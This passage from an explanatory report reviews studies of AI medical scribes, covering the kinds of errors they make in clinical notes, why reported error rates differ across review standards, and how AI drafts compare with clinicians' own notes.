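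Some omissions are visible in the note. One of Scribe B's notes records a prescription but no allergy status, although the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered. A careful reader could see that the information was missing and ask again. In the test by Menz and colleagues, a scribe entered "nil known" for a patient allergic to prawns. That error is harder to notice because the entry looks like a completed check.

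Medication errors also occur in live use. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found such errors in National Health Service records. One draft at Davis included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

Other errors from real clinical use are easier to see. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' changes to AI drafts at the University of California, Irvine. In one example, the draft listed the patient's dose of Keppra, an epilepsy medicine, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg.

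### Invented names, sex and personal history

Invented identities were the second-largest cluster, with 93 findings from 34 consultations and all three products. If the name was inaudible or nobody stated the patient's sex, the scribe often made one up. When a patient gave his name as John Smith, Scribe C described him as "a 32-year-old woman".

A clinician who had just met the patient would probably notice the wrong sex in the note. A later reader would need a clue, such as a male first name beside "she", or the correct details elsewhere in the chart. A reader couldn't tell from an ordinary-sounding name alone that it was invented.

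Scribes with access to the patient's record still make some of these mistakes. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine, where the scribe was connected to the electronic health record. The clinicians described misspelled names and incorrect pronouns. Some also described a spouse's transplant appearing in the patient's history, and a note that included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy order after a nurse came into the room.

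Scribes invent other personal details. Another 28 findings in the audit concern symptoms with made-up or reversed details, such as disturbed sleep when nobody mentioned sleep. Once the clinician has forgotten the visit, the patient may be the only person who can catch such a fabrication. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) reports that a patient who had agreed to AI transcription found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Another doctor reading that letter would have had little reason to doubt it.

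### Diagnoses missing from the note

In 22 consultations, Scribe A left out a diagnosis that the clinician had given the patient. In one, the clinician said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. All 53 findings in the cluster came from Scribe A, across both of its templates, so the cause may be how that product formats its notes.

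A reader could notice this omission, because a plan with no diagnosis looks incomplete. They might even guess the diagnosis from the advice. But they could not tell whether the scribe had left out the clinician's conclusion or the clinician was still unsure.

Scribes can also make the opposite mistake and record a possible diagnosis as confirmed. One clinician at Irvine told Guo and colleagues that the scribe does this unless the clinician says tests are "to confirm" a diagnosis. A later reader of the note may see no sign that the diagnosis was tentative.

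### Invented dates

One patient said a pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C's note described it as "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". The audit produced 44 findings of this kind, 40 of them from Scribe C. A scribe in a clinic could legitimately work out the date of "yesterday", but in the audit the products used the date the team happened to run the recording. The panel rated only two of the 44 as highly important.

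Another group of errors comes from making vague statements precise. In one note, the AI scribe changed "last December" to December 2025, although the patient never gave a year and the date didn't fit the patient's stated age. A reader who compared the date with the age might notice the error. Most invented dates have no such contradiction, and Fox and colleagues suggest that their precision makes them look like careful work.

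### Examinations that never happened

Scribes B and C recorded examination findings for ten telephone consultations, although the transcripts show that no examination took place. All 42 findings were graded critical, meaning the error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. A patient's description of a rash is weaker evidence than a doctor's observation of it, but someone reading the note can't tell which one the finding is based on.

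If the note mentions that the consultation was by telephone, an attentive reader can see that the examination could not have happened. Without that detail, the findings look plausible. Fox and colleagues could not reliably identify every remote consultation in their collection, so they could not calculate how often telephone visits produce this mistake.

### Plans recorded as done

In one consultation, the clinician is still arranging an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but Scribe C's note records it as performed that day. In another, the note records a choice between two antibiotics as two issued prescriptions. Two clusters of such mistakes contain 46 findings, 44 of them graded critical. All three products made mistakes of this kind.

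A reader might look for the missing result of an ECG, or find it odd that a note lists two similar antibiotics together. A referral or blood test recorded as completed would raise less suspicion, because results often arrive later. Checking the patient's orders and prescriptions would usually show whether these entries were correct.

At Davis, a scribe made the reverse error. Its draft note said that a referral would be placed, but the patient already had an appointment at a spine clinic. At Irvine, 40% of the edits that Guo and colleagues classified involved orders and tests. Many of those edits added useful detail rather than correcting a mistake, so the figure isn't an error rate.

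### Smaller clusters

The remaining clusters include the retracted splint, which fitted none of the published categories. Several others also come from only a few consultations, so their counts are weak evidence of how common these errors are. The entries in the last column are again inferred from the form of the error.

| Mistake | Findings (consultations) | Example | Clue in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
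| Distorted diabetes results | 21 (4) | A patient recalls a blood-sugar measure (HbA1c) of about 7.7%, and the note gives 7.0% | None, since both values are plausible |
| Advice that nobody gave | 20 (8) | The clinician asks whether an earlier doctor explained aspirin's risks, and the note records that advice as given at this visit | None |
| Wrong relative in the family history | 18 (1) | A grandmother's breast cancer becomes the mother's | The history section names the right relative |
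| Missing advice about work | 16 (8) | The clinician tells a nurse to stay off work, and the plan leaves it out | None |
| False denials of symptoms | 16 (4) | A patient with inflamed knees "denies" swelling and redness | Conflicting examination findings, if the note includes them |
| Faulty vital signs | 13 (4) | A temperature of 37°C taken at home becomes a clinic measurement of 13.7°C | The impossible value |
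| Urgent warnings made routine | 10 (4) | Sudden weight gain should prompt urgent contact, and the note advises booking a routine appointment | Possibly, if the reader knows why weight gain matters for this patient |

The temperature contains two mistakes. Its value is impossible, and it is wrongly listed in the section for measurements taken at the clinic. Someone might notice the impossible value and correct the number, but still leave it in that section.

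Misplaced text can also hide the source of a statement. Clinicians at Irvine found test results and their own interpretations in the patient history section, and one said that a diagnosis appeared "as if the patient said it". Each statement may be accurate, so a later reader has little reason to suspect that it did not come from the patient. Ha and colleagues also list text in the wrong section among the common errors of the six products they compared.

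### Limits of the audit

Fox and colleagues used recorded and scripted consultations, which tend to be shorter and tidier than those with live patients, and none of the clinicians in the audit was relying on the notes. Errors appeared in 43% of notes from the UK recordings, 28% from the US visits and 17% from the scenarios the team wrote, so the planted traps don't explain the high overall rate. A different mix of consultations could have given a quite different rate.

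The lack of a patient record affects more than names and dates, since a medication list might have helped the scribes recognise a drug name. The audit includes no clinician-written notes from the same consultations, so it can't show whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians. All the consultations were in English and came from primary care or outpatient clinics.

The team did not look for biased language, so the audit provides no evidence on the experts' warning about racial bias. The team also did not estimate how many errors all 12 passes missed, or check the 7,780 candidates that the first model set aside as less important.

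Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo and build evaluation tools commercially, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need outside checking. They used none of their commercial products in the audit and released their prompts and all 618 findings with the supporting transcript quotations. They withheld the scribes' notes because of the vendors' terms, so outsiders can check what people said in each consultation but cannot read the full notes.

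## How often the mistakes occur and why the figures disagree

Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31% of the notes they audited, and Biro and colleagues found errors in 70% of the drafts they tested. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) puts the overall error rate of modern scribes at roughly 1–3%. A review of 30 studies of medical summarization, cited in the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, lists fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, but many of those studies summarized radiology reports or intensive care records rather than conversations with patients.

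These figures conflict less than they seem to. Some are percentages of notes, and others are percentages of sentences or facts. The researchers also used different rules for deciding what counts as an error.

### Counts from real visits

The pilot at the University of California, Davis counted errors in real patients' notes. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The project team asked each physician to check 10 drafts a day on two clinic days. Most checked fewer, and together they checked 356.

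For each draft, the physician answered four questions about possible errors and rated any error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm if left uncorrected). A draft could have more than one kind of error, so the rows overlap.

| Problem | Drafts with the problem | Drafts where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
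| Real information misattributed or included by accident | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Possible bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Omissions were more common than fabrications, but physicians rated 22% of the fabrications as serious, compared with 11% of the omissions. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error before the physician reviewed them.

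Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the drafts were "free from significant errors", though physicians found something wrong with a third of them. That count leaves out errors rated 0. One of these was advice about substance abuse that the clinician had never given, which Fox and colleagues might have counted as a fabrication.

The physicians checked the drafts without a transcript. Half of the checks came more than 3.9 hours after the visit and a quarter more than 21 hours after, so the physicians may have forgotten some of what the scribe left out. On the other hand, the survey defined an omission as anything the physician would have included when writing the note alone, which could cover personal style. Each severity rating was one physician's opinion. The software dates from mid-2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the scribes on sale now.

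Other hospitals have asked clinicians for overall ratings, which are harder to interpret. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 494 notes at Hawaii Pacific Health, collected between December 2024 and February 2025. Clinicians gave 86.6% of the notes 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy, and 82.5% for thoroughness. But a clinician might give a 4 to a good note with one wrong dose. Only 40.5% of the notes received the top mark for accuracy, and the ratings don't show how many of the others contained an error. Ha and colleagues rated the notes from all six products they studied good to excellent, yet found persistent omissions.

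### Counts from tests

In a test, researchers can compare the note with a script or recording of exactly what was said. In the test by Biro and colleagues, published in January 2025, two residents read each of the 11 scripts to each of the two scribes, producing 44 drafts. The residents found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 drafts had at least one.

The residents found problems in more than twice as many drafts as the Davis physicians did, perhaps partly because they had just read the scripts and were looking for errors of any importance. The products and visits also differed.

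For *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues tested four commercial scribes and a free one between December 2024 and February 2025, using recordings of 14 simulated visits. Two clinical experts had already listed the key elements that a good note for each visit should contain. On average, the scribes left out or misreported 26.3% of those elements. The rate was 46.1% for the free product and ranged from 16.7% to 23.3% for the commercial ones.

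Only 4.3% of the elements were wrong or missing in all five notes. About 60% were right in some products' notes and wrong in others, so most of these errors could have been avoided with the same recording.

Two clinicians rated the potential harm of each error. An average of 3.0 errors per visit could have led to moderate or severe harm. Across the 70 notes, 13 errors could have caused severe harm or death, nearly half of them in the free product's notes. The clinicians thought only one could be fatal. In a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor planned to admit the patient immediately and start an intravenous antibiotic. The free product recorded that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

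The lowest of the well-known figures comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and judged 1.47% to be fabricated. They also recorded an omission rate of 3.45%, which Fox and colleagues explain is a share of transcript sentences.

Asgari and colleagues, several of whom worked at the vendor Tortus AI, first posted this work in September 2024. The 1.47% figure pools results from 18 experimental set-ups with different prompts and workflows, so it isn't the error rate of any particular product.

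All of these counts, except those in the 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, come from software that was in use by early 2025. The methods differ too much for the figures to show whether scribes have improved since then.

### Notes, sentences and elements

The table below gives the denominator for each percentage. The figure from Menz and colleagues is for their scribe using audio alone.

| Study | Error counted | Rate | Share of |
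|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Omission | 18% | Draft notes |
| Taylor and colleagues | Fabrication | 11.5% | Draft notes |
| Biro and colleagues | Any error | 70% | Draft notes |
| Fox and colleagues | Any error the panel upheld | 31.3% | Draft notes |
| Anderson and colleagues | Missing or wrong element | 26.3% | Key elements on a checklist |
| Menz and colleagues | Missing or wrong item | 19% | Items in a medication history |
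| Asgari and colleagues | Fabrication | 1.47% | Sentences in notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | Omission | 3.45% | Sentences in transcripts |

A rate per sentence looks much smaller than a rate per note because each note has many sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being fabricated, regardless of the others, a 40-sentence note has about a 45% chance of containing at least one fabrication (1 − 0.9853^40). The chance is about 26% for a 20-sentence note and 69% for an 80-sentence note.

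So the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, with a rate of 1.47%, could have been either more or less reliable than those at Davis, where 11.5% of drafts contained a fabrication, depending on how long the notes were.

The 45% is probably too high, though, because errors tend to occur together. An invented patient sex may recur in every paragraph, and an invented examination may fill several sentences. A noisy recording can also cause many errors in a single note. At a rate of 1.47%, 40-sentence notes average 0.59 fabricated sentences each. If these always came in groups of three, at most 20% of notes could contain any.

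The results from Biro and colleagues show this kind of clustering. If the 127 errors had been scattered at random over the 44 drafts, about 94% of the drafts would have had at least one. Only 70% did, because many of the errors fell in the same drafts.

A rate per checklist element depends on what the experts thought worth listing. A sentence that lists three medicines might contain three elements, and one about the weather contains none. The denominator for omissions per transcript sentence includes everything said in the visit, much of which doesn't belong in the note. In a visit with 200 spoken sentences, a rate of 3.45% would mean about seven omissions.

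Studies that use the same unit can also disagree. Biro and colleagues found 2.9 errors per draft, while Anderson and colleagues found an average of 16.4 per case. Different products and visits could explain some of the gap, but the studies also counted errors differently. The residents in Biro's study decided for themselves what was worth reporting, while the graders in Anderson's had to account for every item on a list.

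### One list of possible errors, reviewed twice

Fox and colleagues measured how much the review standard matters by changing it and keeping nearly everything else the same. They took 115 of the 565 notes in their audit and the 1,295 candidate errors their AI search had proposed for those notes. The panel in the main audit had reviewed these candidates under a strict instruction. For the experiment, Claude Opus 5, one of the panel's two models, reviewed them again under a lenient instruction.

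Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error when in doubt. Grounds for rejection included paraphrase, normal documentation convention, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was "minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

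The team had also saved each model's individual verdicts from the main audit, so they could compare four standards:

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

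Changing the instruction, while keeping the same model and notes, raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Claude reversed 902 rejections and still upheld every error it had upheld before. The share of notes found to have an error rose from 28% to 97%.

The error rate also depended on which model checked the notes. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude did. If the team had used only GPT-5.5, the headline figure might have been closer to one note in two than one in three.

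Neither 28% nor 97% is the true error rate. Clinicians who checked the strict panel's rejections found that some were real errors. The search had proposed an average of 11 candidate errors per note and at least one for 114 of the 115 notes, so a lenient reviewer was likely to flag nearly every note. The clinicians did not check the lenient review, so it isn't clear how many of its additional findings a doctor would bother to correct.

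The instruction affected some kinds of error much more than others. For text under the wrong heading, the share of candidate errors upheld rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. A reviewer can easily defend such text as harmless, but would probably move it if asked to tidy the note.

In the full audit, the strict panel upheld 32% of candidate findings about wrong doses or measurements and only 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite. A wrong number is easy to prove, while there is often room to argue about how firm a plan was. But nearly all the upheld findings about plans recorded as done were graded critical, so the strict standard may have rejected other serious errors of this kind.

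### Two vendors find the same effect

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) wanted to show that strict evaluation exaggerates the amount of fabrication. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. They had a language model write notes from 100 transcripts and used an AI judge to check the statements in each note.

At first the judge counted a detail as a fabrication if nobody had directly stated it, and the average rate was 35.2%. A second version also accepted paraphrases, medical terms and reasonable clinical inferences. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

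The first judge was too literal in some cases. It flagged lisinopril as a fabrication because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril. It also rejected "nausea without emesis" for a patient who had reported nausea and no vomiting.

However, the second judge accepted some statements that are much more open to dispute. The note for the same visit said to consider referring the patient to a specialist if the symptoms persisted. The judge accepted this because it matched clinical guidelines. It may be good medical advice, but the note attributes a plan to the doctor that the doctor never mentioned. The judge also accepted the description "alert, in no acute distress", which nobody had said, as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs.

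The change of definition explains only part of the drop from 35.2% to 9.1%. The second judge could also consult a medical reference database and look for supporting facts throughout the visit, whereas the first checked each section of the note separately. The experiment by Fox and colleagues is better evidence of the effect of the instruction alone.

A preprint by Bergman and colleagues, published in August 2026 and described by Fox and colleagues, compares two ways of checking one vendor's notes from 385 simulated consultations across five countries. All the researchers worked for the vendor. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while unassisted clinicians found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged things that didn't matter.

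More human reviewers might not settle the question. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real. Their agreement scored 0.24, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What holds under every standard

Errors appear in a meaningful share of notes under all of these standards. Even if the true rate were 6.2%, the lower figure from Bergman and colleagues, a clinician who saw 20 patients a day would receive about one faulty draft a day.

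Strict and lenient reviewers also agree on a core of errors. The lenient review by Fox and colleagues upheld all 134 findings that the strict panel had upheld in the same notes, and its looser standard only added to them.

Omissions are common under every standard used to check for them. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis. But one figure comes from AI reviewers with transcripts and the other from physicians relying on memory, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence.

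Omissions are the most common type of error in some studies but not others, depending on the method. They made up 83% and 54% of the errors in the two products that Biro and colleagues tested, 76% in the test by Anderson and colleagues, and 86% in the older ChatGPT-4 experiment by Kernberg and colleagues. They made up only 23% in the audit by Fox and colleagues, where wrong outputs and additions were more common.

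One reason is that the strict panel did not count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. Another AI review of 40 rejected omissions attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule. A clinician who looked for an allergy in the allergy section might well call it missing even if the history mentioned it. But omissions were still only 28% of the errors upheld under the lenient instruction, so the panel's strictness doesn't fully explain the gap. The search method probably matters too. A grader with a checklist looks for each expected fact in turn, whereas only one of the 12 AI searches in the audit was dedicated to omissions.

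Comparisons between products also depend on how strictly errors are judged. Under the strict panel, the share of candidate errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. A hospital choosing between those two by error rate could reach opposite conclusions from the same notes.

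The overall percentage depends most on the standard used, and a vendor may publish a headline figure without stating its standard. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's claim that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information. Missing information counted as a defect only if it was major or critical, so a note could omit many smaller facts and still get a perfect score.

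## AI-written notes compared with notes written by clinicians

Clinicians who write their own notes also mishear patients, forget things and record plans they never carried out, so an error rate for AI drafts alone doesn't show whether AI scribes make medical records worse. An AI scribe adds risk only if its mistakes are more frequent, more dangerous or harder to catch than the clinician's mistakes it replaces.

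### Errors in ordinary notes

Clinicians' own notes leave out a lot. O'Kane and colleagues cite nursing research in which the written record omitted 50.5% of the patient problems that came up in conversation and 20.8% of the interventions. Some of these omissions were probably deliberate, since a note doesn't need to repeat everything. The same review describes dental records as often incomplete or inaccurate.

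Electronic records created another problem because clinicians can paste an earlier note into a new one and edit it. This saves typing but can carry forward a finding that is no longer true. O'Kane and colleagues say copying contributes to "note bloat", but they don't report how many copied statements are wrong.

Errors in clinicians' notes are also hard to measure. For *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), evaluators marked incorrect statements in both machine-written and human notes, and a lead clinician then rechecked two of the human ones. The lead clinician agreed that the first contained two incorrect statements: it described vomit as "bilious", a word the patient hadn't used, and it got a detail about illness in the patient's family wrong. But the lead clinician found nothing wrong with the second note, in which the evaluators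 had marked conditions that the consulting clinician had inferred and the patient had not named. Someone who has only the recording can mistake a clinician's judgment for an error, and this affects most of the comparisons below.

### The Veterans Health Administration study

The largest comparison of multiple AI scribe products with human note-takers, by Ashok Reddy and colleagues, appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 17 April 2026. The Veterans Health Administration, the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), collaborated on the study and funded it.

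UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study of five recorded primary care visits, simulated with trained actors as patients. Eleven AI scribes each wrote a note from every recording. Three clinicians also wrote notes for each visit, drawn from a group of 18 that included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Six of the study's 30 raters assessed each note without knowing whether a person or an AI scribe had written it.

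The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). They scored each note from 1 to 5 on ten attributes, so the total could range from 10 to 50. The total reflects the raters' judgment of quality, not a count of errors. A good note is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, internally consistent, "synthesized" (it reflects an understanding of the patient and the plan), free from hallucination and free from bias.

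Clinicians' notes scored higher than AI-written notes for all five visits. The scores below come from *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026). Only the first three differences were statistically significant.

| Visit | Difficulty in the recording | Clinicians | AI scribes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
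| Chest pain | Patient and clinician wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient had an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician had accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

AI notes also scored lower than clinicians' notes on all ten attributes. The largest gaps were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organization and 1.03 for usefulness (HealthDay, 2026). The gap was about 0.9 for freedom from hallucination and 0.7 for freedom from bias.

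The back pain visit accounts for more than half of the overall gap. If each visit counts equally, clinicians averaged 41.2 and the scribes 32.6, a difference of 8.6 points. Without the back pain visit, the difference falls to 4.9. The results for each attribute combine all five visits, so the noisy recording probably lowered those as well.

Clinicians got their highest score on the same noisy recording, so a person could still hear the important information. But only one visit had background noise, and something else about that visit could have contributed. Noise also doesn't fully explain the scribes' lower scores, because they did significantly worse on the heart failure visit too, which had no reported audio problem. The gaps between the scribes' and clinicians' scores were smallest on the two visits with accented speech. Accents may still have affected the scribes, since the team had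 no unaccented version of the same conversations to compare.

The software was probably about two years old when the results came out. Federal Practitioner reports that the study was part of a VA "technology sprint", a competition for developers. Andrea Fox, in *VA launches $1M AI tech challenge to address clinician burnout*, describes a 120-day sprint on ambient dictation that was due to start on 26 January 2024. The VA announced the finalists on 21 May, according to *VA awards Abridge and Nuance AI contract to help reduce burnout*. Reddy and colleagues probably tested the entries in that sprint, in which case the scores are for software from the first half of 2024. The sprint also invited teams to develop new tools, so some of the 11 products may have been prototypes.

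Reddy and colleagues could not interpret the results for individual vendors because of contractual limits, so a few very poor products could have lowered the AI average while others matched the clinicians.

The human note-takers worked from recordings, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the note-takers didn't face real-world constraints. A doctor in a clinic may have another patient waiting and finish the note hours later. But a doctor who ran the visit would have seen the patient and would know the reasoning behind the plan.

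Nobody edited the AI notes before the raters scored them, so the study compares careful human notes with drafts that a clinician should not sign without reading. Reddy and colleagues similarly conclude that clinicians should treat the output as a draft that needs review. In September 2026, the VA was nevertheless expanding its use of scribes after pilots and seeking a department-wide contract, as Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*.

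### Studies that favour AI notes or find little difference

*A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result, using a similar ten-attribute scale. Two Australian general practitioners (GPs) each ran two simulated consultations with actors and wrote their own notes on a laptop, while four commercial AI scribes generated notes from the audio. Three other GPs watched the videos and scored all 20 notes without knowing that a person had written any of them.

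The unedited notes from the four AI scribes averaged 40, 44, 44 and 45 out of 50, and the GPs' notes averaged 38. With only four consultations, the overall difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.071). The GPs' notes scored lowest for accuracy and thoroughness.

They also came second to last for freedom from hallucination, largely because the raters counted anything nobody had said aloud as a hallucination. One GP told the patient "let's get some blood tests done" and recorded a liver function test. Another note recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only weight. The first GP presumably knew which test to order, so that entry was probably true, but the same entry from an AI scribe would have been a guess.

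Two comparisons with notes from real visits also favoured AI. The Australian outpatient evaluation in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with one note in each pair by a clinician and the other by the scribe for the same appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough and better organized but scored slightly lower for accuracy, 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* reports that unreviewed AI notes outperformed handwritten ones across 49 encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa.

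Vendors have run comparisons too. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, tested the scribe made by Suki, where some of them worked. They used recordings of 97 real visits in five specialties from October 2024. For each specialty, one physician who had not attended the visits wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts. Two reviewers scored each note without knowing whether the AI or a physician had written it.

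The average marks were almost equal, 4.25 out of 5 for the physicians' notes and 4.20 for Suki's. Suki's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.22 against 3.80) but lower for succinctness (3.72 against 4.40). Reviewers preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39%.

The reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether each note contained fabricated content. They answered yes for 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.01). Fox and colleagues argue that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the result reflects the standard as much as the product. The 20% is a poor estimate of how often doctors invent things, because these physicians were writing about visits they hadn't attended. The 11-point difference is more informative because the reviewers answered the same question about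 both kinds of note, but they might still have flagged a reasonable inference more readily in one kind than in the other.

Palm and colleagues may have helped the scribe by excluding recordings with very poor audio, the condition under which the scribes in the VA study did worst. One physician also wrote all the notes for each specialty, so that person's style could decide the result. Both reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's notes, one of them 88% of the time, while both in cardiology preferred Suki's.

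The vendor preprint by Bergman and colleagues, described earlier, is the largest paired comparison. Its automated and human reviewers also checked clinicians' notes for the same 385 consultations. Each reviewer judged both kinds of note, which deals with the problem of the changing standard. But the two error rates that Fox and colleagues quote from the preprint are both for the AI notes, so they aren't enough to determine which kind of note contained more errors.

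The table shows the quality scores from four of these studies, converted to an average mark out of 5 for each attribute. For the VA study, each visit counts equally.

| Study | Who wrote the clinicians' notes | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Clinicians working from recordings | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Palm and colleagues | Physicians working from recordings | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Foo and colleagues | The GPs who ran the consultations | 3.8 | 4.0 to 4.5 |
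| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | Clinicians documenting their own appointments | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Clinicians' notes scored higher than AI notes when the clinicians worked from recordings, but lower when they also had to run the visit. The Groote Schuur result fits this pattern. Clinicians may write worse notes when they are also looking after a patient, as they normally are. Or reviewers may mark down notes for including things the treating clinician knew but didn't say aloud. There are too few studies to separate these explanations, and they tested different products.

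### Fewer omissions, more fabrications

The comparisons suggest that scribes change the mix of errors. O'Kane and colleagues conclude from direct comparisons with clinicians that AI was less likely to omit information but more likely to fabricate it or add irrelevant detail. Suki's notes fit that pattern. The VA study is an exception, since the scribes did worst on thoroughness there, perhaps because the software missed so much of the noisy conversation.

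This is compatible with the finding that omissions are often the most common error in AI drafts, because a draft can omit many things and still omit fewer than a busy doctor would.

Swapping omissions for fabrications may not be an even trade, though, since the physicians at Davis rated a larger share of fabrications as serious.

### How reliable the ratings are

Most of these comparisons depend on raters' impressions, and raters using PDQI-9 often disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which each of 220 emergency department notes received two ratings. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, so the score depended more on the rater than on the note.

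Foo and colleagues found moderate agreement on total scores but poor agreement on six of the ten attributes, including freedom from hallucination. No one has formally validated the two attributes added to the original scale, which cover hallucination and bias. Some of the agreement scores may be low only because the notes barely differed on those attributes, which makes agreement about the differences hard to detect.

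Most of the apparent advantage for AI in their results came from one rater. On average, this first rater scored the AI notes 12.5 points above the GPs', while the other two put the gap at about 2 points. The raters also disagreed about the GPs' notes, which the first gave an average of 27 out of 50 and the second gave 46. Foo and colleagues suggest that raters favour notes that resemble their own.

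Palm and colleagues report much higher agreement, above 0.7 on every attribute in three of their five specialties, but they used a more forgiving measure. It compares the spread of the raters' marks with the spread that random marking would produce:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the actual marks ÷ variance of random marks)

On a five-point scale, random marks have a variance of 2. If one reviewer gives a note 4 and the other gives it 5, the variance is 0.5, a quarter of that, so the agreement is 0.75, which counts as high. Two reviewers who differed by a point on every note would therefore appear to agree well, even though a one-point gap is larger than most of the differences between Suki and the physicians.

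Reddy and colleagues had six raters for each note, and averaging over more raters makes scores steadier. Disagreement among raters is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 23.5 points, but it could more easily explain gaps of about 3 points.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* cites an evaluation by Tierney and colleagues in which AI notes scored 48 out of 50 on a modified PDQI-9, far above the average for any scribe in the VA study.

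A note can score well on a reliable quality measure and still contain dangerous errors, because it can gain marks for being organized and detailed. In an early study by Baker and colleagues, ChatGPT's notes scored 35.9 on the PDQI-9 quality scale, compared with 31.6 for dictated notes and 30.4 for typed ones. But 4 of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained fictitious elements, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*.

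### Comparing signed notes

The next doctor to treat a patient normally reads a signed note, not a draft. The important question for patients is therefore whether signed notes that began as AI drafts contain more harmful errors than signed notes that clinicians wrote without AI. The quality comparisons above can't settle this because they tested AI notes before a clinician had corrected them.

Clinicians' review could reverse the result. In the study by Palm and colleagues, 31% of AI drafts and 20% of ordinary notes contained a fabrication. At those rates, clinicians would have to fully correct just over a third of the faulty drafts for the two rates to match. Correcting half would lower the rate for AI-assisted notes to 15.5%, while correcting a tenth would leave it at about 28%. This calculation treats all fabrications as equally harmful and takes both percentages at face value, so it shows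 only how much the comparison depends on the clinician's review.

O'Kane and colleagues cite research on older dictation software in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a person checking dictation mostly looks for wrong words, while an AI scribe also selects what to include in the note.

Taylor Anderson, who led the test of five scribes described earlier, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". A few studies come close:

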